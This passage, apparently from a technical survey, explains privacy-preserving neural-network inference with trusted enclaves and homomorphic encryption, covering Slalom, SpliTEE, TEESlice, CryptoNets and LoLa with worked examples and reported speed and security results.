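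Tramèr and Boneh consider preparing masks in advance worthwhile when inputs arrive irregularly and need fast processing. A larger speed-up uses up the masks sooner. If the online phase is 10.7 times as fast as the enclave alone, an hour of preparation supplies masks for less than six minutes at full speed. A service that is busy all day gains nothing, because the enclave spends as long preparing masks as it would have spent processing the images itself.

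The prepared values also take up space. The enclave can regenerate each r from its seed, but it has to store every f(r), encrypted, in the host's memory or on disk. VGG-16's linear layers produce 13.6 million numbers per image. At four bytes each, that is about 54 MB per image, or 54 GB for a thousand images.

Later systems have tried to avoid this overhead by storing a small set of masks and mixing them in new proportions each time. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, broke systems of this kind. They recovered the secrets that protected one layer of an 8-billion-parameter language model in about six minutes, and bypassed the integrity checks of two other systems. With the safe alternative, in which the enclave computes fresh masks during inference, the first token of the answer took 187 seconds to appear, against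 3.61 seconds with the stored set.

*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) makes fresh masks with less computation. The client draws a random vector e with only a few non-zero entries and stretches it into a full-length mask r = Ge, where G is a public matrix. It computes the product WG once, for all future inputs. Since Wr = (WG)e, the client can then remove the mask by combining only the few columns of WG that match the non-zero entries of e. For a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, the client's work, including checking the result, took 7.27 ms, compared with 135 ms for the multiplication itself. The masks are no longer perfectly random, so privacy depends on a standard cryptographic assumption that they look random to anyone who does not know e. Merbaum and colleagues name the large amount of space needed to store the products as a key bottleneck.

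### Checking the GPU's answers

Slalom's check comes from a method that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977 for testing whether a matrix product is correct. Let x be the input of a linear layer with weight matrix W, and let y be the result after the enclave has removed the mask. The correct result is xW. The enclave picks a secret random vector s, with one number for each output. If y is correct, then

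y · s = (xW) · s = x · (Ws)

so the enclave computes both ends and compares them.

Computing Ws takes as many multiplications as computing xW, so this check saves nothing for a single input unless Ws is already known. A batch of inputs could share one Ws, but Slalom instead relies on the weights never changing. The enclave computes s̃ = Ws once, keeps it, and for each input only compares y · s with x · s̃, which takes one multiplication for each number in x and y. A VGG-16 convolution with a 14×14 input, 512 channels and 3×3 filters needs about 462 million multiplications, while one check needs about 200,000.

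To see it work, give the layer in the earlier example a second output with weights (1, 3). The correct result for x = (3, 4) is now y = (9, 15), modulo 17. Let s = (3, 2). Then

s̃ = (2·3 + 1·2, 5·3 + 3·2) = (8, 21), which is (8, 4)
x · s̃ = 3·8 + 4·4 = 40, which is 6
y · s = 9·3 + 15·2 = 57, which is also 6

If the GPU's answer leads to (9, 14) instead, y · s is 55, which reduces to 4, and the enclave stops. But (11, 12), which is also wrong, would pass because it gives 57, as the correct result does. A host that knew s could easily find wrong answers that pass, so s must stay secret.

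If the enclave draws each entry of s uniformly from a set S with |S| elements, a wrong answer passes the check with probability at most 1/|S|. Let d = y − xW be the error. The check passes only if d · s = 0. Since y is wrong, some entry dⱼ is not zero, so whatever the other entries of s are, at most one value of sⱼ makes the sum zero. The enclave picks that value with probability at most 1/|S|. Repeating the check k times with independent vectors lowers the bound to 1/|S|ᵏ. For a network with n linear layers, the probability that a wrong answer passes in any layer is at most n/|S|ᵏ.

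Slalom checks each layer twice and draws s from the whole numbers between −2¹⁹ and 2¹⁹, so a wrong result for a layer passes with probability below 1 in 2⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. For a network with 50 layers, the host's chance of getting any wrong result past the checks is less than 1 in 22 billion.

The enclave can reuse s and s̃ for later inputs, but this weakens the check. With the same secret, the chance of fooling it grows at most in proportion to the number of attempts, so a host that tampered a billion times would have at most about a 0.1% chance of succeeding on a given layer. If it succeeded, it could repeat the same alteration until the enclave changed its secret. Merbaum and colleagues object that the reused secret leaks over repeated queries. Their check needs no long-lived secret. It applies an error-correcting code to the results, so that one wrong number causes many errors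 in the encoded version, and then tests a few places at random.

Precomputing s̃ also solves the memory problem that slowed MLCapsule. During the online phase, the enclave no longer needs the weights, only one number of s̃ for each input of each linear layer, and it can use the same s throughout the network. VGG-16 has 9.1 million such inputs, so the memory needed falls from 550 MB to 36 MB. A second check on each layer needs a second set of these numbers, which would bring the total to about 73 MB, still within the 90 MB available.

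### Speed compared with the enclave alone

Tramèr and Boneh ran Slalom on an Nvidia TITAN XP graphics card and an Intel Core i7-6700, the processor Hanzlik and colleagues also used for MLCapsule. The table gives the throughput of the online phase as a multiple of the baseline, which is the same network running entirely in the enclave on one processor thread.

| Network | Checks only | Masks only | Masks and checks |
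|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 20.3 | 13.0 | 10.7 |
| MobileNet, fused | 6.4 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| MobileNet, standard | 3.6 | not given | not given |
| ResNets with 18 to 152 layers | 6.6–14.4 | not given | 4.4–9.0 |

The ResNet figures with masks come from a preliminary version that performed all the operations but did not use correct values of f(r).

MobileNet gains less because its designers had already reduced the arithmetic in each layer, while masking and checking still take a few operations for each number that enters or leaves the layer. The fused version of MobileNet removes the non-linear step between the two halves of each separable convolution, so the enclave can check both halves at once.

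Most of Slalom's speed gain comes from doing less arithmetic. The full VGG-16 does not fit in protected memory, which slows the baseline, but on the same processor outside SGX, where memory was not a constraint, masking and checking were still 8.1 times as fast as computing the network directly. For the fused MobileNet, they were 3.9 times as fast.

The GPU accounts for at most 10% of Slalom's running time, and the enclave spends the rest on masks, checks and non-linear layers. Even an infinitely fast GPU would therefore make Slalom only about 1.1 times as fast. The enclave is hard to speed up. When Tramèr and Boneh ran up to four threads, VGG-16 did not get faster, and MobileNet's speedup was less than 1.5 times.

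### The host sees the weights

Slalom hides the input but not the weights. The GPU multiplies the masked input by unencrypted weights, which the host can copy from the GPU's memory. This is harmless if the host owns the model or the weights are public, but a company running its model on rented servers would expose the weights to the servers' owner.

The user learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answers reveal, because the user communicates only with the enclave. The enclave can also send a commitment with each answer, a kind of fingerprint of the weights, so that users can confirm that their answers all came from the same model. Without it, the company could run a cheaper network for some users and every check would still pass.

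Masking the input also doesn't hide the size of each layer's input, which the host needs to run the GPU. For a language model, this size reveals the length of the prompt.

### Language models

Slalom suits image classifiers, whose non-linear layers take little compute. Language models are harder to split because of attention, the step that computes how much each token should draw on the tokens before it. Attention multiplies two matrices that both depend on the prompt, so the enclave cannot prepare f(r) for this product in advance. The product has an entry for every pair of tokens, so a prompt of 6,000 tokens gives 36 million entries per attention head. The model then applies softmax, a non-linear function that takes an exponential of every entry.

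Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, measured a Slalom-style split that checked the GPU's work but did not hide the prompt. As prompts grew longer, moving attention data and computing softmax in the TEE took up much of the time. Their own system, VeriAttn, also gives softmax to the GPU, and the TEE only checks the result. With outputs of 10,000 tokens, the split took 3.86 to 5.42 times as long per token as VeriAttn, so it was slower than running everything in the TEE, which took 2.21 to 3.15 times as long. The split was faster than the TEE alone on the first token after a 6,000-token prompt, taking 2.60 to 3.38 times as long as VeriAttn, compared with 3.14 to 5.19 times for the TEE.

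### SpliTEE: noise in place of exact masks

*SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) applies Slalom's division of labour to language models and changes the masks. The aim is to hide the user's prompt from the provider, who owns the model and the machine. The trusted part is a whole virtual machine protected by Intel TDX, a newer TEE with far more memory than the early SGX enclaves. The GPU is an ordinary one.

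The GPU does most of the multiplications by fixed weights: four projections in the attention part of each layer, two in the feed-forward part, and the final step that scores every possible next token. The TEE does the softmax, the normalisation and the multiplication of the two attention matrices. It also does the large linear step that ends each feed-forward part, because the input to that step can vary so widely that hiding it would take too much noise.

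SpliTEE masks each vector x with η, a vector of random noise drawn from a bell curve (Gaussian) distribution. As in Slalom, the TEE prepares Wη in advance, uses each η once, and recovers Wx by subtraction. However, it works directly with decimals and does not round to whole numbers modulo a prime. The amount of noise follows from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one item of the data behind it, here one token of the prompt. The standard deviation is

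σ = Δ / ε

Δ is the largest possible distance between any two tokens' vectors at that point in the model, and ε sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values adding more noise. After normalisation, for example, Δ is at most 2√d · ‖α‖₄, where d is the length of the vector (3,072 in Llama-3.2-3B, one of the two models tested) and ‖α‖₄ measures the size of the layer's learned scaling factors.

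#### Speed and quality

Batan Arachchige and colleagues ran Llama-3.2-3B on 45 prompts of about 100 tokens, in batches of 15. On average, running the whole model in the TDX virtual machine took 14 times as long as on the same machine's unprotected GPU, and SpliTEE took 8.4 times as long. Masking made SpliTEE only 8 to 9% slower than the same split without noise, so most of the remaining slowdown comes from the work left on the processor and from the exchange of data. With a second model, Qwen3-4B, SpliTEE took 36 seconds for 800 tokens, compared with almost 83 seconds in the virtual machine alone.

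SpliTEE is useful mainly where the GPU has no protected mode. Nvidia's Hopper GPUs have one, and its overhead is below 7% for most language-model queries, according to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models.

Unlike exact masking, adding noise to decimals loses precision. A 32-bit number holds about seven digits. If the TEE adds 98,765.43 to 1.234567, the computer stores 98,766.66, and subtracting the noise leaves 1.23. More noise removes more digits of the original. At ε = 10, all 100 answers were identical to those of the unprotected model. At ε = 1, 84 were identical, and at an average ε of about 0.08 only 10 were, though most still had a similar meaning.

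When Batan Arachchige and colleagues used exact masks in the style of Slalom, none of the 100 answers were identical, and that version was almost 5 seconds slower for 800 tokens. They attribute the different answers to rounding. Their version used 8-bit values and a prime of about 10 million, but exact masks do not require such coarse rounding. Maverick uses exact masks with 31-bit numbers and adapts its rounding to the data. Its perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, differed from the original model's by at most 0.04% for two Qwen models and 0.2% for the much larger Llama 4.

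#### What the noise guarantees

An exactly masked number is equally likely to take any value, whatever the input was. With Gaussian noise, the masked vector is centred on the true one, so each masked vector reveals a little about the input. Suppose an observer knows that a prompt is one of two equally likely prompts that differ in a single token, and sees one masked vector for that token. The observer's best guess is right half the time with an exact mask, and up to 69% of the time with SpliTEE's noise at ε = 1.

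The leaks add up because the GPU receives the same prompt in many forms. The ε values of separate steps combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Llama-3.2-3B has 169 offloaded multiplications, so with separate noise at ε = 1 for each, the combined ε for one token is √169 = 13, even before the model generates any text. That guarantee would allow the observer to be right almost every time. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that a full accounting should include every offloaded step, but they leave some out because the noise needed would be overwhelming, and they rely on attack experiments instead.

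In those experiments, the attacker was a copy of Llama-3.2-3B trained to reconstruct prompts from the data that the GPU receives. Without masks, about 72% of the tokens in its reconstructions appeared in the original prompts. With noise at ε = 1, the figure was 13%, lower than the 22% overlap between unrelated prompts. The attack also failed at ε = 1,000 and succeeded only at 2,500. This suggests that the noise protects prompts much better in practice than the formal limit implies, partly because Δ assumes the worst possible pair of tokens. But each attacker saw data from at most one layer. The experiments did not test an attacker who combined data from all the layers, which the formal guarantee does not cover either.

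SpliTEE also assumes that the provider may look at the data but runs the GPU honestly. It has no counterpart to Freivalds' check, so a provider could change the answer by returning wrong results without the user noticing. As in Slalom, the provider sees the weights.

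## TEESlice: keeping only part of the model in the enclave

MLCapsule hides the weights from the customer but leaves the customer's GPU idle, while Slalom uses the GPU but exposes the weights to it. Many designs compromise by keeping the most sensitive layers or weights in the enclave and leaving the rest unprotected on the GPU, mainly because the enclave is slow and has little protected memory. A GPU with its own protected mode would solve both problems but is expensive. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a price of about $30,000 for an Nvidia H100 in June 2024, and less than $2,000 for an RTX 4090 gaming card, which has no such mode.

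Keeping only part of the model in the enclave works only if the exposed part is of little use to a thief. Designers assumed that someone who copied the exposed part would learn little more than someone who could only query the model. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *No Privacy Left Outside*.

### What the exposed part gives away

The assumed attacker owns the device, can read everything outside the enclave, and has a public pre-trained model. Developers usually build an image classifier by downloading a network trained on a large public dataset and continuing to train it on their own data (fine-tuning). Much of what the enclave hides therefore resembles weights that anyone can download. The original tests of DarkneTZ and Magnitude, two of the systems below, used only attackers without such a model.

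The attacker can also query the protected model, but the number of queries must be less than 1% of the size of its training set, and the model returns only the predicted label, without confidence scores. Zhang and colleagues checked 24 popular Android apps that run models on the phone, and all of them returned only labels.

They sorted earlier designs into five kinds and rebuilt one system of each kind, using its designers' settings. The attacker tried to obtain a working copy of the model and to determine whether a given image was in its training data. The table averages the results over three networks (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16) and four image datasets.

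| What stays in the enclave | System | Accuracy of the stolen copy | Correct guesses about training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 84% | 70% |
| The last layer | DarkneTZ | 78% | 64% |
| The first four layers | Serdab | 79% | 67% |
| The largest 1% of the weights, and the ReLUs | Magnitude | 76% | 62% |
| A random 20% of the layers | SOTER | 73% | 58% |
| The ReLUs, with disguised weights on the GPU | ShadowNet | 78% | 70% |
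| Everything | none | 24% | 50% |

With the whole model in the enclave, the attacker had only the public model and the labels. The attacker's copy was right 24% of the time, and the guesses about training data were no better than chance. All five partial designs let the attacker make a copy nearly as good as the original. On average across cases, these copies were 3.8 to 4.3 times as accurate as the one made with the whole model in the enclave. ShadowNet disguises the weights it sends to the GPU, but the attacker recovered 95% of them.

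Moving more of the network into the enclave makes theft harder, but it loses most of the speed gained by dividing the network. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the arithmetic each design had to shield before theft became as hard as it is for an attacker who sees only the output labels. For the four designs whose shielded share can be adjusted, the averages ranged from 82 to 95%. The researchers take an enclave to be about 30 times slower than a GPU, so a network that runs in 1 second on the GPU would take 30 seconds in the enclave, and about 27 with 90% of the work there.

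The share of the arithmetic that the enclave had to do was also unpredictable. When the enclave kept the last layers of AlexNet, 39% was enough for two of the image sets, but the other two needed 100%. An owner would have to run the attacks on each new model to find the right setting.

### Separating the private part before training

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to dividing the network after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network, which spreads private information across all of it. Their system, TEESlice, divides the network before fine-tuning.

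1. The owner takes a public pre-trained network as the backbone and leaves its weights unchanged.
2. The owner adds *slices*, small extra layers that carry the output of one backbone layer to another one or two layers further on. Each slice is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it accompanies.
3. Training on the private data adjusts only the slices and an importance score for each, which scales the slice's output.
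4. The owner removes the slices with the lowest scores and retrains, repeating this as long as accuracy stays within 1% of an ordinary fine-tuned model's.

On the customer's device, the GPU holds only the backbone's linear layers, which the customer could have downloaded anyway. The enclave runs the slices and the non-linear layers. It masks the data it sends to the GPU and checks the results, as Slalom does, but the masks protect the slices' weights rather than the input, which belongs to the customer. The values passing between layers contain the slices' output, and a customer who saw enough of them could work out the weights.

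An earlier system, eNNclave, also used a public backbone but kept only the last layer private. Its accuracy fell by 34% on average in Zhang and colleagues' tests. To avoid this loss, the private layers apparently have to extend deeper into the network, as TEESlice's slices do.

TEESlice needs a public network to build on, so a company that trains its model from scratch has no public part to leave on the GPU. Saini and colleagues point out that the attack also relies on the victim having started from a public model.

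### Security, accuracy and speed

Against the same attacker, the copies stolen from TEESlice were right 29% of the time on average, compared with 24% for the label-only attacker. Guesses about training data stayed 50% accurate. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the same protection as shielding the whole model, which slightly overstates the result. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the stolen copy reached 31%, compared with 15% using labels alone. The original model reached 93%, so the copy was still of little use. When they allowed the attacker up to 30,000 queries on a harder set of images, they found no significant difference between TEESlice and full shielding.

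The enclave did 4.95% of the arithmetic on average. Li and colleagues extended the tests to five networks and 20 cases, and the average share fell to 3.44%. The stolen copies were 1.32 times as accurate as the label-only attacker's copies, compared with 3.85 to 4.56 times for the five older designs.

Zhang and colleagues report no overall loss of accuracy, but the networks lost some on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. ResNet18 fell from 79.9% to 76.8%, and in the extended tests ResNet34 fell from 81.0% to 76.5%. Both drops are well above the 1% that the pruning step was meant to allow.

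Zhang and colleagues measured speed on a desktop PC with an Intel Core i7-8700 processor and an Nvidia GTX 1080 GPU. The ranges cover the four sets of images.

| Network | Whole network in SGX | TEESlice | Plain GPU | TEESlice's overhead factor against the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 6.6 images/s | 41–86 images/s | 495 images/s | 5.8–12 |
| ResNet18 | 7.7 images/s | 47–65 images/s | 289 images/s | 4.4–6.2 |
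| VGG16 | 1.6 images/s | 42–73 images/s | 103 images/s | 1.4–2.4 |

TEESlice was about 40 times as fast as the enclave alone for VGG16 and about 8 times as fast for the other two networks, an average of 18. Zhang and colleagues used ResNet18 as the backbone throughout, even in models that replaced VGG16, and ResNet18 is much faster than VGG16 with or without protection. The figures for ResNet18 itself are therefore the fairest measure of how much the protection slows inference.

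The GPU took only 2.8% of TEESlice's running time. The slices took 40%, data transfer between the enclave and the GPU 36%, and the non-linear layers 21%. These figures exclude the time spent preparing the masks offline. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the provider could prepare the masks instead, but the device would then need a steady supply of them.

### Language models

Language models fine-tuned with LoRA already have layers that can serve as slices. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a pair of thin layers beside each large one. A layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs has about 16.8 million weights. A LoRA pair with 8 numbers in the middle has 65,536, or 256 times fewer. Li and colleagues put the LoRA layers in the enclave and prune the ones with the smallest weights. In the original study, Zhang and colleagues tested TEESlice on BART,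 an older language model, with three text-classification tasks. Stolen copies of the protected model were right 55.5% of the time, compared with 56.1% for the label-only attacker's copies and 81.5% for copies of the unprotected model.

Attention is as hard to mask here as in Slalom, because both of the matrices it multiplies depend on the prompt. Li and colleagues propose replacing some attention steps with a simpler version that multiplies only by fixed weights. The simpler version is less accurate, so each layer learns a number β during training that mixes the two:

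output = β · (ordinary attention) + (1 − β) · (simpler attention)

Training rewards small values of β. After training, the layers with the smallest β switch to the simpler version, which the GPU can compute on masked data.

*SecureInfer*, by Nayan, Zhang and Sun (2025), shields much more than the LoRA layers. According to its list of components, the SGX enclave runs the LoRA layers, the projections that prepare data for attention, the attention multiplication, and the linear layers of the feed-forward part. The GPU handles the embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, along with the activation functions and additions. In the abstract, however, the enclave keeps the non-linear layers and the GPU does other matrix multiplications on masked data. The timings fit the abstract better, since the enclave would do nearly all the arithmetic under the division in the list.

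Nayan and colleagues measured an average latency of 118 ms per token for SecureInfer, compared with 57 ms on an RTX 4090 GPU alone and 554 ms entirely in the TEE. SecureInfer took 2.06 times as long as the GPU alone and was 4.7 times as fast as the TEE. The tests used a LLaMA-2 model cut down to four layers, a 300-token prompt and a batch size of 1.

The plain-GPU baseline is slow, at 17 tokens per second. Nayan and colleagues give a range of 5 to 20 for compressed models such as the full LLaMA-2 7B on much weaker devices. A faster baseline would make the overhead factor larger. The listed processor, an Intel Core i9-14900KF, belongs to a generation of desktop chips without SGX, so the enclave timings may come from Intel's simulation mode, which runs enclave code without the hardware protection or the slowdown it causes.

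Nayan and colleagues tested SecureInfer against an attacker who sends 1,000 queries and trains a copy of the model on the answers. With the defences on, the copy matched 56.4% of the original's tokens. This attacker sees only the answers and never touches the GPU's memory, so the protection must come from the slight randomness SecureInfer adds to its answers, and the test does not show whether the enclave hides enough. Nayan and colleagues did not test it against the attacker from *No Privacy Left Outside*. An attacker with the device in hand could also download the public LLaMA-2 weights, which are the starting point of the kind of attack that defeated the five older designs.

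### Newer designs and newer attacks

Some designers have gone back to dividing the network after training, with a better choice of what to hide. *TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) scores each block of weights by how much it contributed to training and how differently it behaves from the same block in the public model. It then shields the highest-scoring blocks until a simulated thief does almost no better than with everything shielded. In tests on four networks, with an attacker who had the public model, stolen copies were 1.03 times as accurate as under full shielding. On average, TensorShield was 4.3 times as fast as a system that ran the whole network in the TEE. But the tests used the same kind of attack that guided the choice of blocks, so a better attack might still succeed. The comparison also leaves out TEESlice.

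Other systems follow ShadowNet and disguise all the weights on the GPU. Adding a full set of random numbers to the weights would hide them well, but removing the effect would take the enclave as much arithmetic as running the layer itself. Designers therefore use disguises that take less computation to remove, such as shuffling and rescaling columns of weights or adding random numbers in a simple pattern. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the disguises in three such systems from 2025, ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO, leave enough of the original weights' structure for an attacker with the public model to build a copy that performs about as well as the original. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) also reports a break of ArrowCloak. Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that held stolen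 copies to the label-only level on average, but they tested it only against their existing attack, not one adapted to the new disguise.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, disguise the non-linear steps as well, so the GPU can run the whole network without interruption. The enclave handles only the input and the final answer, whereas in TEESlice it exchanges data with the GPU at every layer. Amulet's latency was 2.8 to 4.8 times that of the unprotected models. Mao and colleagues also prove that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals.

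Attacks on disguised weights do not apply to TEESlice, because its GPU weights are public. Its security depends on the enclave and on using each mask only once. Saini and colleagues broke a system that reused stored masks. Their copy of its 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.34% on a mathematics test, the same as the original, and ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected original.

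## CryptoNets and its successors: computing on encrypted inputs

Unlike MLCapsule, Slalom and TEESlice, homomorphic encryption needs no enclave, because the host computes on ciphertexts that only the user can decrypt. Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues (2016) ran a small neural network this way in *CryptoNets*. The network classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 28×28 greyscale images, with 99% accuracy.

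### One encrypted inference

1. The user generates a secret key and some public helper keys, and sends the helper keys to the host.
2. The user turns each pixel into a whole number, encrypts it and sends the ciphertexts.
3. The host runs the network on the ciphertexts. It multiplies them by its own readable weights, adds the results, and applies a polynomial where the network would normally have a ReLU.
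4. The host returns ten ciphertexts, one for each digit from 0 to 9.
5. The user decrypts the ten scores and picks the highest.

The user can go offline between steps 2 and 5, unlike in Gazelle and similar protocols, where user and host compute together.

A toy version of the encryption shows how the host can compute without the key. Let the messages be the digits 0 to 9, let the secret key be 7, and do all arithmetic modulo 1,000. To encrypt m, the user picks a random number a and a small error e, and sends the pair (a, b), where

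b = 7a + 100m + e

To decrypt, the user computes b − 7a, rounds it to the nearest hundred and reads off the digit.

| Step | a | b | b − 7a | Decrypts to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt 4, with e = 3 | 123 | 264 | 403 | 4 |
| Encrypt 2, with e = −2 | 58 | 604 | 198 | 2 |
| Add the two pairs | 181 | 868 | 601 | 6 |
| Multiply the first pair by 2 | 246 | 528 | 806 | 8 |
| Multiply the first pair by 17 | 91 | 488 | 851 | 9 |

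The answer in the last row should be 8, because 4 × 17 = 68 and the digits wrap around at 10. But multiplying by 17 also turned the error of 3 into 51, which is more than half of 100, so the result rounded to the wrong digit. This error is the noise in a ciphertext. The user cannot leave it out, because without it anyone who knew a few messages could solve for the key. In real schemes, a, b and the key are polynomials with thousands of coefficients, and the numbers are hundreds of bits long.

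### Why depth is expensive

Multiplying two ciphertexts takes much more computation than multiplying a ciphertext by an unencrypted weight. Each ciphertext is a pair, but the product of two pairs has three parts, and the host must use the helper keys to reduce it to a pair again. *Faster CryptoNets* (Chou, Beal and colleagues, 2018) lists the time that CryptoNets spent on each layer. The first squaring step did 845 ciphertext multiplications in 81 s, about 96 ms each. The middle layers did about 275,000 multiplications by weights in 127 s, less than 0.5 ms each, including the additions.

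Using larger numbers in the ciphertext leaves more room for the noise that these multiplications add, but it makes the encryption easier to break unless the polynomials get longer. Every operation then takes more time, so adding a layer slows down all the other layers as well.

The message also grows, because squaring a number doubles its number of digits. The space it needs therefore grows exponentially with the number of squaring steps. The network in *Low Latency Privacy Preserving Inference* (Brutzkus, Elisha and Gilad-Bachrach, 2019) had only two squaring steps, but it needed room for 93-bit messages and polynomials with 16,384 coefficients.

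Bootstrapping, which Craig Gentry introduced in 2009, gets around the limit on noise. The host uses an encrypted copy of the secret key to run the decryption procedure on the noisy ciphertext while the data stays encrypted, which produces a new ciphertext with less noise. Bootstrapping is slow, so CryptoNets and the two successors described below avoid it by using networks with only two non-linear steps.

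### Replacing ReLU

CryptoNets replaces ReLU with x², which takes one multiplication of ciphertexts and works well on handwritten digits. In unencrypted tests by Chou and colleagues, a network using x² classified 99.17% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 99.13% for one using ReLU.

It works badly in deeper networks. On CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs, a network with eight convolutional layers reached 86.8% with ReLU and only 59.9% with squares. Large values get larger with each squaring, which makes training unstable. Chou and colleagues instead used polynomials that stay close to the original function near zero. Their version of ReLU is

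0.125x² + 0.5x + 0.25

This polynomial stays within 0.25 of ReLU between −4 and 4. Outside that range the error grows quickly. At x = 10 it gives 17.75 instead of 10, and at x = −10 it gives 7.75 instead of 0. The network therefore rescales its values before each activation to keep most of them near zero. With this polynomial, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76.0%, much better than with squares but still almost 11 points below ReLU. A higher-degree polynomial would fit better, but it would need more ciphertext multiplications.

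### Two ways to fill the slots

The slots of a ciphertext can hold data from many images at once or many pixels of one image.

CryptoNets puts one pixel of many images in each ciphertext. Suppose a user has three images with two pixels each, (4, 2), (1, 5) and (3, 0). The first ciphertext holds all the first pixels, (4, 1, 3), and the second holds all the second pixels, (2, 5, 0). To apply the weights (2, 1), the host computes

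2 · (4, 1, 3) + 1 · (2, 5, 0) = (10, 7, 6)

and has the results for all three images. This takes as long as it would for one image, since the unused slots would have gone through the same arithmetic anyway.

LoLa, the system of Brutzkus and colleagues, puts many pixels of one image in each ciphertext. The host must now add numbers in different slots of the same ciphertext, which requires rotation, an operation that shifts every number by a chosen number of slots. For example, an image might have four pixels, (4, 2, 1, 3), with the weights (2, 1, 3, 1).

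| Step | Slots |
|---|---|
| Multiply by the weights | 8, 2, 3, 3 |
| Rotate by one slot | 3, 8, 2, 3 |
| Add the two rows above | 11, 10, 5, 6 |
| Rotate the sum by two slots | 5, 6, 11, 10 |
| Add the sum and its rotation | 16, 16, 16, 16 |

Every slot now holds the answer, 16. Each rotation doubles the number of products summed in each slot, so 1,024 pixels need ten rotations. With CryptoNets' packing, the same sum would take 1,024 ciphertexts and 1,024 multiplications.

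### CryptoNets: 250 seconds for one image or 4,096

A CryptoNets pass over MNIST took 249.6 s on a single PC. Each ciphertext had 4,096 slots, so a full pass classified 4,096 images. That is about 61 ms per image, which matches the 59,000 predictions an hour that Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues report.

Some later work gives 205 s instead, a figure from Brutzkus and colleagues, who reran the original code on an Azure machine with eight virtual processors. They list it beside the original throughput of 59,000 an hour, but at 205 s a pass the throughput would be about 72,000 an hour.

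The encrypted input takes up 367.5 MB, or almost half a megabyte for each of the 784 pixels, while an unencrypted image takes up 784 bytes. The encrypted size is the same whether the user fills one slot or all 4,096, so a full batch needs about 90 KB per image. The user's computer must also encode and encrypt the input, which took 44.5 s for CryptoNets, and decrypt the result, which took 3 s, according to Chou and colleagues.

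All the numbers in a ciphertext share one key, so the 4,096 images have to come from the same user. A hospital with thousands of scans to classify overnight could fill the slots, but a patient with a single image would wait more than four minutes while the host computed on 4,095 empty slots.

### Faster CryptoNets: fewer and cheaper multiplications

Chou and colleagues designed for that single image. They changed the weights in two ways.

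First, they pruned the network, keeping between 6 and 15% of the connections in each layer, and retrained it. Then they rounded the remaining weights to powers of two, again with retraining. Their scheme encodes a whole number as a polynomial whose coefficients are the number's binary digits, so 5, or 101 in binary, becomes x² + 1, while 8, or 1000, becomes x³. A power of two therefore becomes a single term, and multiplying a ciphertext by a single term only shifts and scales its coefficients, which is quicker than a full polynomial multiplication. But the whole polynomial now represents one number instead of having slots for many, so each pass handles one image.

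| | CryptoNets | Faster CryptoNets |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications by weights | 296,842 | 23,952 |
| Multiplications of two ciphertexts | 945 | 945 |
| Time for the network | 249.6 s | 39.1 s |
| Encryption and decryption | 47.5 s | 6.7 s |
| Size of an encrypted image | 367.5 MB | 411.1 MB |
| Accuracy | 98.95% | 98.71% |

Only part of the 6.4-fold speed-up comes from the new weights. Chou and colleagues timed their own system on a six-core Intel Core i7-5930K but took the CryptoNets times from the 2016 paper, which used an older encryption scheme. The first non-linear step multiplies 845 pairs of ciphertexts in both systems, and pruning does not speed it up, yet its time fell from 81 s to 23.4 s. Newer software and hardware must account for that drop. Brutzkus and colleagues rewrote CryptoNets with a newer version of the same encryption library, better memory management and several threads,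 and it took 24.8 s on their Azure machine. That is less time than Faster CryptoNets took, although the machines differ.

Pruning also shifts the bottleneck to the two non-linear steps, which took 36% of the time in CryptoNets and 67% in Faster CryptoNets. These steps involve no weights, so further pruning cannot speed them up.

### LoLa: 2.2 seconds for one image

LoLa performs each non-linear step with a single multiplication of ciphertexts. It does this by changing how it packs the numbers, choosing for each layer the arrangement that requires the least computation.

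1. The first layer slides a 5×5 window over the image and stops at 169 positions. The user sends 25 ciphertexts, one for each place in the window, each holding the pixels that fall in that place at all 169 positions. The host multiplies each ciphertext by one weight and adds up the 25 results, which gives the output at all 169 positions. It does this for five sets of weights.
2. The host combines the five results into one ciphertext with 845 numbers and squares it. CryptoNets needs 845 multiplications of ciphertexts for the same step.
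3. The host copies the 845 numbers eight times within one ciphertext. One multiplication by weights, followed by rotations, then gives eight outputs of the next layer, so 13 rounds cover all 100.
4. The host squares the 100 outputs with one multiplication and computes the ten scores.

This took 2.2 s on the machine that needed 205 s for the original CryptoNets, with the same network and the same accuracy of 98.95%. Brutzkus and colleagues attribute a factor of 11.2 in the speedup to the packing and a factor of 8.2 to faster software. A smaller network with only one squaring step took 0.29 s and reached 96.92% accuracy.

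Plain inference on such a network takes milliseconds, so encrypted inference on one image is still at least hundreds of times slower. LoLa also loses the ability to process many images in the time it takes to process one. The rewritten CryptoNets takes 24.8 s for a full ciphertext of images, so it is faster for a user with twelve or more.

The packing also saves memory, which matters for larger networks. Brutzkus and colleagues used LoLa to run a CIFAR-10 network whose first hidden layer has 16,268 values. CryptoNets would need a ciphertext for each value, which would take hundreds of gigabytes of memory, while LoLa used 12 GB. LoLa took 730 s per photograph, with an accuracy of 74.1%. Faster CryptoNets reached 76.7% on CIFAR-10 but took more than six hours per photograph.

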